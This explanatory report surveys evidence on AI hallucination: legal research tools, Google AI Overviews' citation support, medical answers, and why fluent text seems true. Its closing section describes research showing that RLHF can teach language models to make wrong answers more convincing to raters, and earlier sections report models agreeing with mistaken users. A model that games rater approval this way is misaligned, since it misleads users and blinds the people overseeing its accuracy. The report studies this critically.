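The theory is also limited by what it counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but assumes that the training data contains only valid ones. Its theorems therefore explain why a model departs from accurate text. The paper only briefly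 and informally discusses models that repeat inaccurate text, as the ferry chatbot does with the typing error.

### Legal research tools

Law is a demanding test for RAG because the relevant documents often are old, contradict one another or apply only in certain places. The two companies that dominate legal research in the United States also made some of the boldest promises about RAG. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

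Magesh and colleagues tested these promises with 202 questions, which they registered publicly in advance so they couldn't pick questions to suit the results. Eighty were general legal questions (including some from bar exam preparation), 70 had answers that depended on place or time, 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in May. People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. Another grader relabelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time.

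Magesh and colleagues classed an answer as incorrect if it contained any false information, and as misgrounded if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it or didn't apply. In one of their examples, "There is no right to same sex marriage in the United States" is incorrect. An answer that correctly affirms the right but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about the questioning of suspects, is misgrounded. They count both as hallucinations. They call an answer incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources for its main claims.

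| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19–20% | 62% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41–42% | 25% | 33% |

The last column is an upper limit on the share of answers that misstated the law, because it also includes true answers with bad citations. With 202 questions, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI's 17% and six or seven for Westlaw's 33%, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

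Ask Practical Law AI had a low overall hallucination rate mainly because it seldom gave a full answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. Retrieval helped much less than the advertising implied, though all three tools still had lower overall rates than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that answered without looking anything up.

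Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong. If Lexis+ AI's answers were as long as Westlaw's and the risk per word stayed the same, the 17% for Lexis+ AI would rise to about 26%. Length might explain roughly half of the gap.

### Three false answers taken apart

Similarity can mislead a search, as it did when Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional person. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a real citation, but a Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, and hardly any later case has cited it. The researchers think the search picked this document because its embedding was close to that of the name in the question. The plaintiff was William Luther, and the word "judge" occurs nine times in about 900 words. The model then wrote as if the document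 answered the question.

In another answer, Lexis+ AI described when police may search a car for a driver's identity papers. It relied on a Californian case, *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez*. Both cases are real and concern such searches, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.*, so the answer was wrong. As in the ferry company example, the rule was outdated, though here the cited source contained the correct one.

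Westlaw's tool made a different mistake with *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a case about the online game Second Life. It stated that the court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created. The cited passage reads "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection", and Linden was the company that the player had sued. The search had found the right passage, and the answer repeated most of its key words, but it attributed the company's promise to the court. A lawyer could not rely on that promise as precedent because it was not a court ruling.

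Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinated answers by likely cause. An answer could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

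Lexis+ AI failed mostly at the search and Westlaw mostly at the writing, so better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more. For example, a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, led Lexis+ AI to a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When Ask Practical Law AI was asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, it retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, and the tool had to identify that issue before it could look for the right documents.

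The figures for agreeing with a mistaken user are low because the tools generally corrected false assumptions or, in the case of Practical Law, refused to answer. All the causes are partly guesswork, because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages the model had received.

### The dispute over the test

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4. The legal technology site LawNext reported that critics called this comparison unfair. Practical Law is a collection of guides and templates, while Lexis+ AI searches cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters said the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it wasn't meant to do, and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The "nearly zero" remark had also been about AI-Assisted Research.

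The critics were right about the comparison, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times, granting it after the first version of the study came out. In the retest, the product the company had recommended gave more accurate answers than Practical Law but hallucinated 33% of the time, about twice as often. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower rate.

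LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis had found far fewer hallucinations and that the researchers had never contacted it. He also said that a new version, released in late April 2024, fixed many of the problems, and that "hallucination-free" referred to linked citations, which let a user click through and review the source. Magesh and colleagues consider this definition too narrow, because a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would satisfy it.

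Magesh and colleagues made their questions difficult on purpose, and say that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers get bad answers in daily work. The results are strong evidence against the claim that RAG had eliminated hallucinations, but much weaker evidence about what an average user experienced, even in 2024.

### What is known in 2026

The study behind the 2024 rates covers neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released in August 2025, according to LLRX. These newer products may be considerably better, so the 2024 rates shouldn't be used to describe them.

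Some of the same errors still appear in court filings. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs by Steven Howe, a lawyer of 40 years. Howe's staff had uploaded court documents to the AI tool CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and Howe then spent six hours adding to it. The court became suspicious partly because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Three quotations in that brief did not appear in the sources it cited, and Howe admitted that the AI had produced them.

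The brief also misdescribed two real cases about longer sentences for people who lead a crime. It said the court had reversed such an increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did set an increase aside, but because of a question about how to count the participants. The brief said the reason was a lack of evidence that the defendant had directed anybody, although the defendant had conceded doing so. That false reason made the case look useful to Howe's client when it was irrelevant.

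The Sixth Circuit refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It cited Magesh and colleagues to warn that tools from trusted legal companies can also be wrong. One case isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many CoCounsel drafts contained no such errors or had them corrected before filing.

A month earlier, the same court had sanctioned two other lawyers. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes a similar pattern in their briefs, which attributed a sentence about frivolous lawsuits to a real case about how to set lawyers' fees. *Farris* is more informative about legal research tools because Howe named the product he had used.

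The law firm Kegler Brown concludes from *Farris* and a Seventh Circuit decision of the same spring that courts agree lawyers must check what AI writes for them, but disagree on how severely to punish those who don't. All the authorities cited in *Farris* existed, so checking only that they existed would not have been enough.

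## How often are AI search answers false, or unsupported by their sources?

In a test on difficult factual questions in early 2026, Google's AI search gave a wrong answer about 9% of the time. Claims that the cited pages don't support are more common. Three studies from 2026 put their share between 11% and about half. All three examined AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini models write from web pages and that appear, with links, above the ordinary search results. Google reports that more than 2 billion people see them. The 9% figure measures how often answers were false, while the other figures measure how often the cited pages didn't support a claim. As with the Tarnwick Bridge and its guidebook, a claim can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

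### Claims compared with the cited pages

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview, its AI-generated summary, for 7,583 of them (13.7%). Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements. It then compared 98,020 claims with the text of the pages each overview cited and gave each claim one of five labels.

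| Label | Share of claims | Example from an overview | What the cited pages contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | That time, but for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical length |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another |
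| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A plan to loop around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

Xu and colleagues get the 11.0% by counting clear and vague claims as supported and the rest as unsupported. About 4.1% of all claims conflicted with a cited page, and 7.0% did not appear in any cited page that the software could read.

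All of these figures measure whether sources support a claim, so the claim about AXS may well be true. The Oscars example shows that "vague" is a generous label, because when one year's ceremony ended doesn't show when the next one will. If vague claims counted as unsupported, the unsupported rate would be 15.4%.

Unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews. The average overview contained 13 claims. If each had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% of overviews of that length would be fully supported, but 42% were. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims were supported.

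Two people checked 100 of the software's verdicts by hand, 20 for each label. After settling their differences, they agreed with 98 and judged the other two too generous. This is good evidence that the software rarely flags a claim when the passage it matched to that claim supports it. The evidence is weaker for claims that passed, because one mistake among 20 "clear" verdicts is compatible with an error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%, and most claims received that label. The checkers also worked from the pages the software had matched to each claim. The software lists no page for an omitted claim, so it is unclear how hard they looked for support it had missed.

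In 100 overviews that the researchers checked for missed claims, the software failed to extract 273 facts, about a sixth of the total.

A larger problem is that it did not read pages on social media and video sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which received about 14% of the citations. It therefore counted a claim as unsupported if the only support was in a YouTube video. Xu and colleagues calculate that the rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3% if these pages supported every claim that the other sources omitted or contradicted in the overviews that cited them. That figure is too low, because a claim that contradicts one cited page still contradicts it when a video agrees with the claim. Counting only the omitted claims as supported gives a floor of about 6.7%.

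In the "Climate" category, which consisted largely of weather queries, the cited pages supported only 48% of claims. Xu and colleagues explain that the overviews took temperatures and chances of rain from Google's live data, and that the cited pages had changed by the time the software read them. A claim could therefore be true when Google published it and unsupported a few hours later. A claim can also become false while its source still supports it, if the facts change and the page is not updated.

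The websites cited in overviews had an average credibility rating of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. Xu and colleagues conclude that a source's quality is largely independent of whether it supports the claims citing it, but they report no correlation coefficient, and their figures by subject are mixed. Sources about sport rated slightly higher than sources about health, yet health had the highest share of supported claims, at 95%, while sport was only about average. Shopping, however, was low on both measures. The conclusion is still plausible, because a model can misreport a reputable page, for example by describing the Artemis II flyby as an orbit.

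### More correct answers, fewer with full support

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, analysed Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. Oumi tested them with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used to compare two OpenAI models. It ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The table combines Oumi's account with The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The 54% is this report's calculation from the two figures above it.

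| | Property counted | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | Truth | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that lacked full support | Support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | Both | About 54% | 39% |

An overview counted as correct if GPT-5 judged that it matched the reference answer to the question. Nobody checked whether the rest of the overview was true. Oumi's checking model, HallOumi++, separately examined whether each claim was supported by the overview's sources, and an overview failed that test if even one claim was unsupported.

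The cited text supported 67% of the individual claims in the Gemini 3 overviews. Oumi suggests that support may have fallen because models that reason before answering hallucinate more. Longer overviews would also reduce support, since each extra claim could be one that the cited text doesn't support.

In some of the wrong answers, Google found the right page but misreported it. The Decoder describes an overview that linked to a website listing the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but stated that there was no record of his induction. When asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found a suitable tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. Anyone who opened the links and read carefully could have caught both mistakes.

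Oumi has a commercial interest in the result. Its account of the study advertises its platform for building models like HallOumi, and a high rate of unsupported claims makes such models look more necessary. Oumi also checked the software by hand on only small samples. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi++ made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negatives. Even if it wrongly flagged none of the 25, its true rate of false alarms could be above 10%.

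The Decoder adds that a 9% error rate would mean millions of wrong answers every hour at Google's scale. That rate comes from OpenAI's SimpleQA test, whose questions are unusually hard because OpenAI kept only those that at least one AI model had failed. Applying it to ordinary searches probably makes the estimate too high, but the test can't show by how much.

### Why one study finds 11% and the other a third

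The questions in the two studies were very different. More than half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sport, and news sites usually state the time of a match or the result of a draw plainly. SimpleQA's questions are about more obscure facts, such as the year a museum opened, which only a few pages may mention.

The two studies also differed in how much text their checking software received. Xu and colleagues supplied the full text of every cited page that they could read. Oumi supplied only the fragment of the page to which each link pointed, and the page's title and address. If an overview takes a name from that fragment and a date from the next paragraph, the date counts as supported in Xu and colleagues' study but unsupported in Oumi's. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may use other parts of the page, or sources that Google does not show. Its method arguably tests whether the link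 leads a reader to the evidence, which is stricter than testing whether the evidence is somewhere on the page.

The samples also differed. Oumi kept only overviews whose citations all pointed to fragments that the software could find. Xu and colleagues kept overviews that cited unreadable social media pages. Those overviews raised their rate, so the gap would have been wider without them. Neither team ran the other's check on its own overviews, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the text.

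The gap between the two studies almost disappears when support is counted by overview instead of by claim. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 42% of overviews had support for every claim. In Oumi's, 44% of the correct Gemini 3 overviews did. In both counts, more than half of the overviews contained something that the checked text did not support, although Oumi's leaves out overviews with wrong answers. Length can explain why the rates per overview are similar when the rates per claim are so different. An overview with two claims, each with a 67% chance of support, is fully supported 45% of the time, while one with 13 claims needs a much higher rate per claim to do as well.

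### Wrong reference answers and wrong sources

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said Oumi's study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains incorrect information and does not reflect what people search for, according to The Decoder. Google prefers its own SimpleQA Verified, which contains about a quarter of the same questions, with fact-checked answers.

SimpleQA contains errors, and *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 3%. If the same rate applies to the questions in Oumi's test, the 91% could be off by up to three percentage points in either direction. The real share of correct overviews would be 94% if the overviews gave the true answer wherever the reference answer was wrong, because the grader would have marked those answers wrong. It would be 88% if the overviews repeated the wrong reference answer each time, because the grader would have marked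 those false answers right.

Wrong references could likewise explain at most three points of the six-point improvement from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, and only if Gemini 3 matched every wrong reference and Gemini 2 matched none.

Errors in a benchmark's reference answers matter more as scores approach 100%. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA. Because some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, a system that answered every question truthfully would score only about 97%, and one that scored 99% would have to match some of the wrong answers.

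Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified differ by only about three percentage points, and left readers to decide whether it should have used a dataset made by Google. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about errors. The complaint that the questions are unrepresentative is harder to dismiss, but it applies equally to SimpleQA Verified, whose questions come from the same collection.

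Sources can be wrong, just as reference answers can. Google's AI overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. According to The Decoder, it had drawn on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contained conflicting information. As with the guidebook's misprint, checking the overview against a page with the wrong year would make the error look correct.

Of the 5,380 sources that Google cited in Oumi's test, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth. Google cited Facebook in 7% of the incorrect overviews and 5% of the correct ones. The difference is small, and it might exist because harder questions led Google both to cite social media and to make more mistakes.

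### Medical questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI answers to health questions were accurate separately from whether their sources supported them. In September 2026, the researchers submitted 3,611 questions to Google from HealthBench, OpenAI's test built from realistic health conversations. Google returned an AI overview for 96.4% of them. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, an instruction that none of the cited pages contained.

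Agnoli and colleagues used a public version of Oumi's HallOumi to measure support. It classified 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check as supported. This calculation excluded factual claims without a citation, which made up 20.8% of all statements in the overviews.

HallOumi turned out to be too strict, and the researchers corrected for this. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders found support for 67 and HallOumi for 54. From the number of disagreements, one can work out that HallOumi recognised 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1%) and wrongly accepted 3 of the 33 unsupported ones (9.1%). If *s* is the true share of supported statements, then

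0.471 = 0.761 *s* + 0.091 (1 − *s*),

which gives *s* = 0.567. This matches the corrected figure of 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report. The correction rests on only 100 statements, and their 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%. Oumi used a newer version of HallOumi in its own study. If that version is also too strict, its 67% is too low.

Even the corrected figure is far below the 95% that Xu and colleagues found for health. Agnoli and colleagues suggest the gap arises because their questions were more complex and the checking software was different. But complexity made little difference in their own data, where support fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex. Another likely reason is that Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages an overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for that particular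 statement. The 95% also comes from only 74 health overviews.

GPT-4.1 graded the overviews' accuracy against criteria that physicians had written for each question. An overview could, for instance, gain points by stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose points by recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available accuracy points. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost points, so the score does not mean that 46% of the overviews' claims were false.

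Two other results are more relevant to falsehood. Of the 861 overviews given a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. For 2,065 overviews, physicians had also named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Even among overviews that had passed the general check, 28% contained such a claim. Graders told only to look for errors evidently miss many that they can find when told what to look for.

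The 22.2% applies only to overviews where physicians expected a specific mistake. That is about 13% of all 3,474 graded overviews, but nothing is known about specific errors in the overviews outside that group. The grading is also uncertain, although GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another.

Accuracy and support were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews without citations also scored about as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or may write first and find citations afterwards. Both are possible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The accuracy score mainly reflects missing content, and checking whether a page supports an overview's statements can't detect what the overview leaves out. HallOumi's mistakes would also weaken any real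 correlation. The result does show that a well-cited overview is not necessarily a good answer to a medical question, but supported statements may still be more likely to be true than unsupported ones.

### Other tools, with and without a search

Earlier studies also found citation problems in AI tools other than Google's. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 audit for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in which Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar found that ChatGPT Search confidently misattributed material in most of the cases they tested. They also cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that between 50% and 90% of statements from models with web access were not fully supported by their sources. These studies measured attribution and support rather than truth, and the tools have changed since.

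Fan and colleagues tested newer models with and without web search, using 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Some of the legal questions came from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools. Another language model asked a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a judge based on GPT-5-mini looked up the sources, reading whole web pages and PDFs where necessary. A claim counted as a hallucination if the cited work did not exist, if its details were wrong, or if it did not support the claim.

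One model accurately cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test's questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, the test was designed to use questions whose answers would not change over time.

The table shows hallucination rates for two models. For programming, the rate is the percentage of answers that used a package, function or argument that does not exist. This is closer to a test of truth than the other rows, which show the percentage of claims without proper support.

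| | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. The increases for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude in programming are small enough to be due to chance. Without search, a model must cite papers from memory and can easily attach the wrong reference to a true statement, so the high rates without search are not rates of false statements.

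On research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a missing or wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, and Claude's from 38.6% to 7.0%. Claims citing real sources that did not support them remained common, at 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Claude. Fan and colleagues attribute some of this to the models being unable to open PDFs from the links they found, so the models may have cited papers without reading the full text. Claude cited more encyclopaedia-like pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably explains part of the difference between them.

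In the three subjects with citations, the rate generally rose during the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later, because the model receives its own earlier answers along with each new question. In programming, the rate tended to fall, apparently because follow-up questions tend to narrow to a single function or error.

On about 120 claims from ten answers, the judge's verdicts on whether the source supported the claim matched those of two postgraduate students 87.9% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. Fan and colleagues also deliberately made the questions hard by favouring details that appear on few web pages, so their rates should be higher than in everyday use. The models date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may do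 better.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models declined to answer more often about artworks and papers that Fan and colleagues had invented than about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known paper leaves enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess but too little to make it reliable, while an invented paper leaves none. A model that declines to answer about an invented paper may therefore still give false details about a real one.

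## Why do readers take fluent answers for true ones?

In April 2026, the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise one of his own papers, and Claude replied that it proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. As Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, he and Kirsten Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups, one for people with mental health needs and one for refugees and people seeking asylum, and analysed the poems participants wrote about environmental change. They didn't measure memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also got the year of publication wrong.

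The claim was easy to believe because it was about poetry, the paper's subject, and read like a confident abstract. Illingworth calls the 27% figure "the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked". "Poetry improves memory" would have been just as false a description of the paper, but including a figure suggests that somebody measured something. Only someone who knew the paper or opened it could have noticed that the claim was invented.

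In Illingworth's experience, newer models seldom invent references but now tend to overstate real findings, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause. Such errors are probably harder to spot, because most of the sentence matches the source. Illingworth adds that people stop looking for mistakes as mistakes become rarer.

### Ease of reading and judgements of truth

Psychologists have studied a more general tendency to believe what is easy to take in. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, define processing fluency as how easy it feels to process a stimulus, such as a sentence. Good writing presumably increases it, but so do things unrelated to content. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list print contrast, fonts, handwriting and the familiarity of a speaker's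 accent. In one experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people were more likely to believe rhyming sayings, such as "birds of a feather flock together", than versions that didn't rhyme, such as "birds of a feather flock conjointly".

In the classic test, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether they were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the harder ones true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easy ones significantly more often.

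The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015). If the judgements followed two bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen easy statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen hard one about 54% of the time.

The effect of colour contrast on belief may also be unreliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. After combining their results with published ones, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought. Studies of coloured text are therefore weak evidence for any claim about AI answers.

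### Repeated content

The evidence for repetition is much better. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. On the same bell-curve assumption, a repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 60% of the time. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements about as much as those of true ones.

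A statement can seem truer to people who have already read the same idea in different words. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) showed people sentences such as "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag". They later mixed paraphrases, such as "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys", with new statements. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), people rated the paraphrases 4.52 on average and the new statements 4.09. High print contrast raised ratings by only 0.10. An AI answer that restates a common misconception in new words could likewise seem truer to readers who have met the idea before.

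Ease of reading can't be the whole explanation. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment in which reading "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" helped people process the true statement "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi" faster but made them less inclined to believe it. Some researchers therefore think people judge a statement by how well it fits what they already have in memory. If so, a reader who doesn't know the facts has little reason to doubt a false answer, however easy or hard it is to read.

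### Useful answers with poor citations

These experiments mostly used single sentences of trivia. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), is an early study of whole AI answers. Its 34 raters judged answers from four search tools to 1,450 questions. They rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5 before comparing its sentences with the cited pages.

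| Tool (early 2023) | Fluency | Usefulness | Citations that supported their sentence | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The correlation between usefulness and citation accuracy was −0.96, but it comes from the averages of four tools, so it can't show that the more useful of two answers from the same tool had worse citations. The averages in the table give a correlation of about −0.84 between fluency and citation accuracy, which could easily arise by chance with four points.

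Liu and colleagues also offer an explanation in which the raters were not fooled. Bing Chat often copied from the pages it cited, which made its citations accurate but its answers less relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, which the raters were right to find less useful.

Raters gave YouChat's answers the highest scores for fluency and usefulness, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. The study didn't check whether the other sentences were true, and many may have been. But the raters' first impressions clearly didn't show whether they could verify what they had read. The tools have changed a great deal since 2023, so the figures are out of date.

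### Longer explanations and honest hedges

A more direct test is to ask people how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), with 301 participants and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants saw a question and the model's answer with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence, which participants didn't see, from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

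When readers saw ordinary explanations, they rated a correct answer as more likely to be right than a wrong one in only 59% to 60% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The models' own confidence scores ranked the pairs correctly 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, short ones, and a bare phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, people were more confident in the right answer than the wrong one in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with the bare phrase, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

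The phrases strongly affected readers' confidence in the answers. Confidence was highest with "I am sure", lower with "I am somewhat sure", and lowest with "I am not sure", even though the researchers assigned the phrases without regard to whether the answer was right. Readers take a confident tone at face value, so a hedge helps them only if it reflects real doubt and otherwise misleads them.

To test the effect of accurate hedges, the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. People's estimates then followed the model's actual accuracy more closely than with ordinary explanations. But participants didn't answer the multiple-choice questions any better themselves. Most were not specialists, and knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't show which answer is right.

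### Warnings and citations

A general warning that some information may be false seems to do less than an honest hedge. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, repetition made statements seem truer by 0.34 standard deviations when people got a warning at first reading and by 0.44 when they did not. The difference was not significant after adjustment for other features of the studies. In experiments by Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), reported in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, however, warnings made people more sceptical at first reading and reduced the extra belief that came from repetition.

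Two other interventions worked better in the meta-analysis. When people had to judge whether a statement was true the first time they saw it, the effect of repetition was 0.10, compared with 0.47 when they simply read it. Signs that a particular statement was false, such as feedback or an unreliable source, made repeated statements slightly less believable than new ones on average. Plain labels had no reliable effect, but that result is based on only five measurements.

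A notice under every chatbot answer that the chatbot can make mistakes is like the general warnings, because it applies equally to true and false answers. This comparison is only suggestive, since the experiments used trivia, headlines and similar claims, not AI answers. A citation may be more useful because it can lead readers to evidence about a specific claim. Until someone opens it, though, it only makes the answer look careful, like the 27%. Liu and colleagues suspect that users may not check the sources of an answer that seems helpful and sounds confident.

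### What happens when raters' approval becomes the goal

Developers use people's ratings both to compare models and to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict which answers people will approve, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Since raters often prefer fluent answers, the language model can improve its score without being right more often.

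Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *c*, and raters approve a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. Their overall approval is

*c* *t* + (1 − *c*) *f*.

If a model gets 50% of its answers right, and raters approve 70% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, they approve 58.5% of all answers. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 70% of those too, overall approval rises to 70% although the model gets no more answers right. Approval would then contain no information about whether an answer is true.

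*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another task, students had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could run their own tests on it.

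| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
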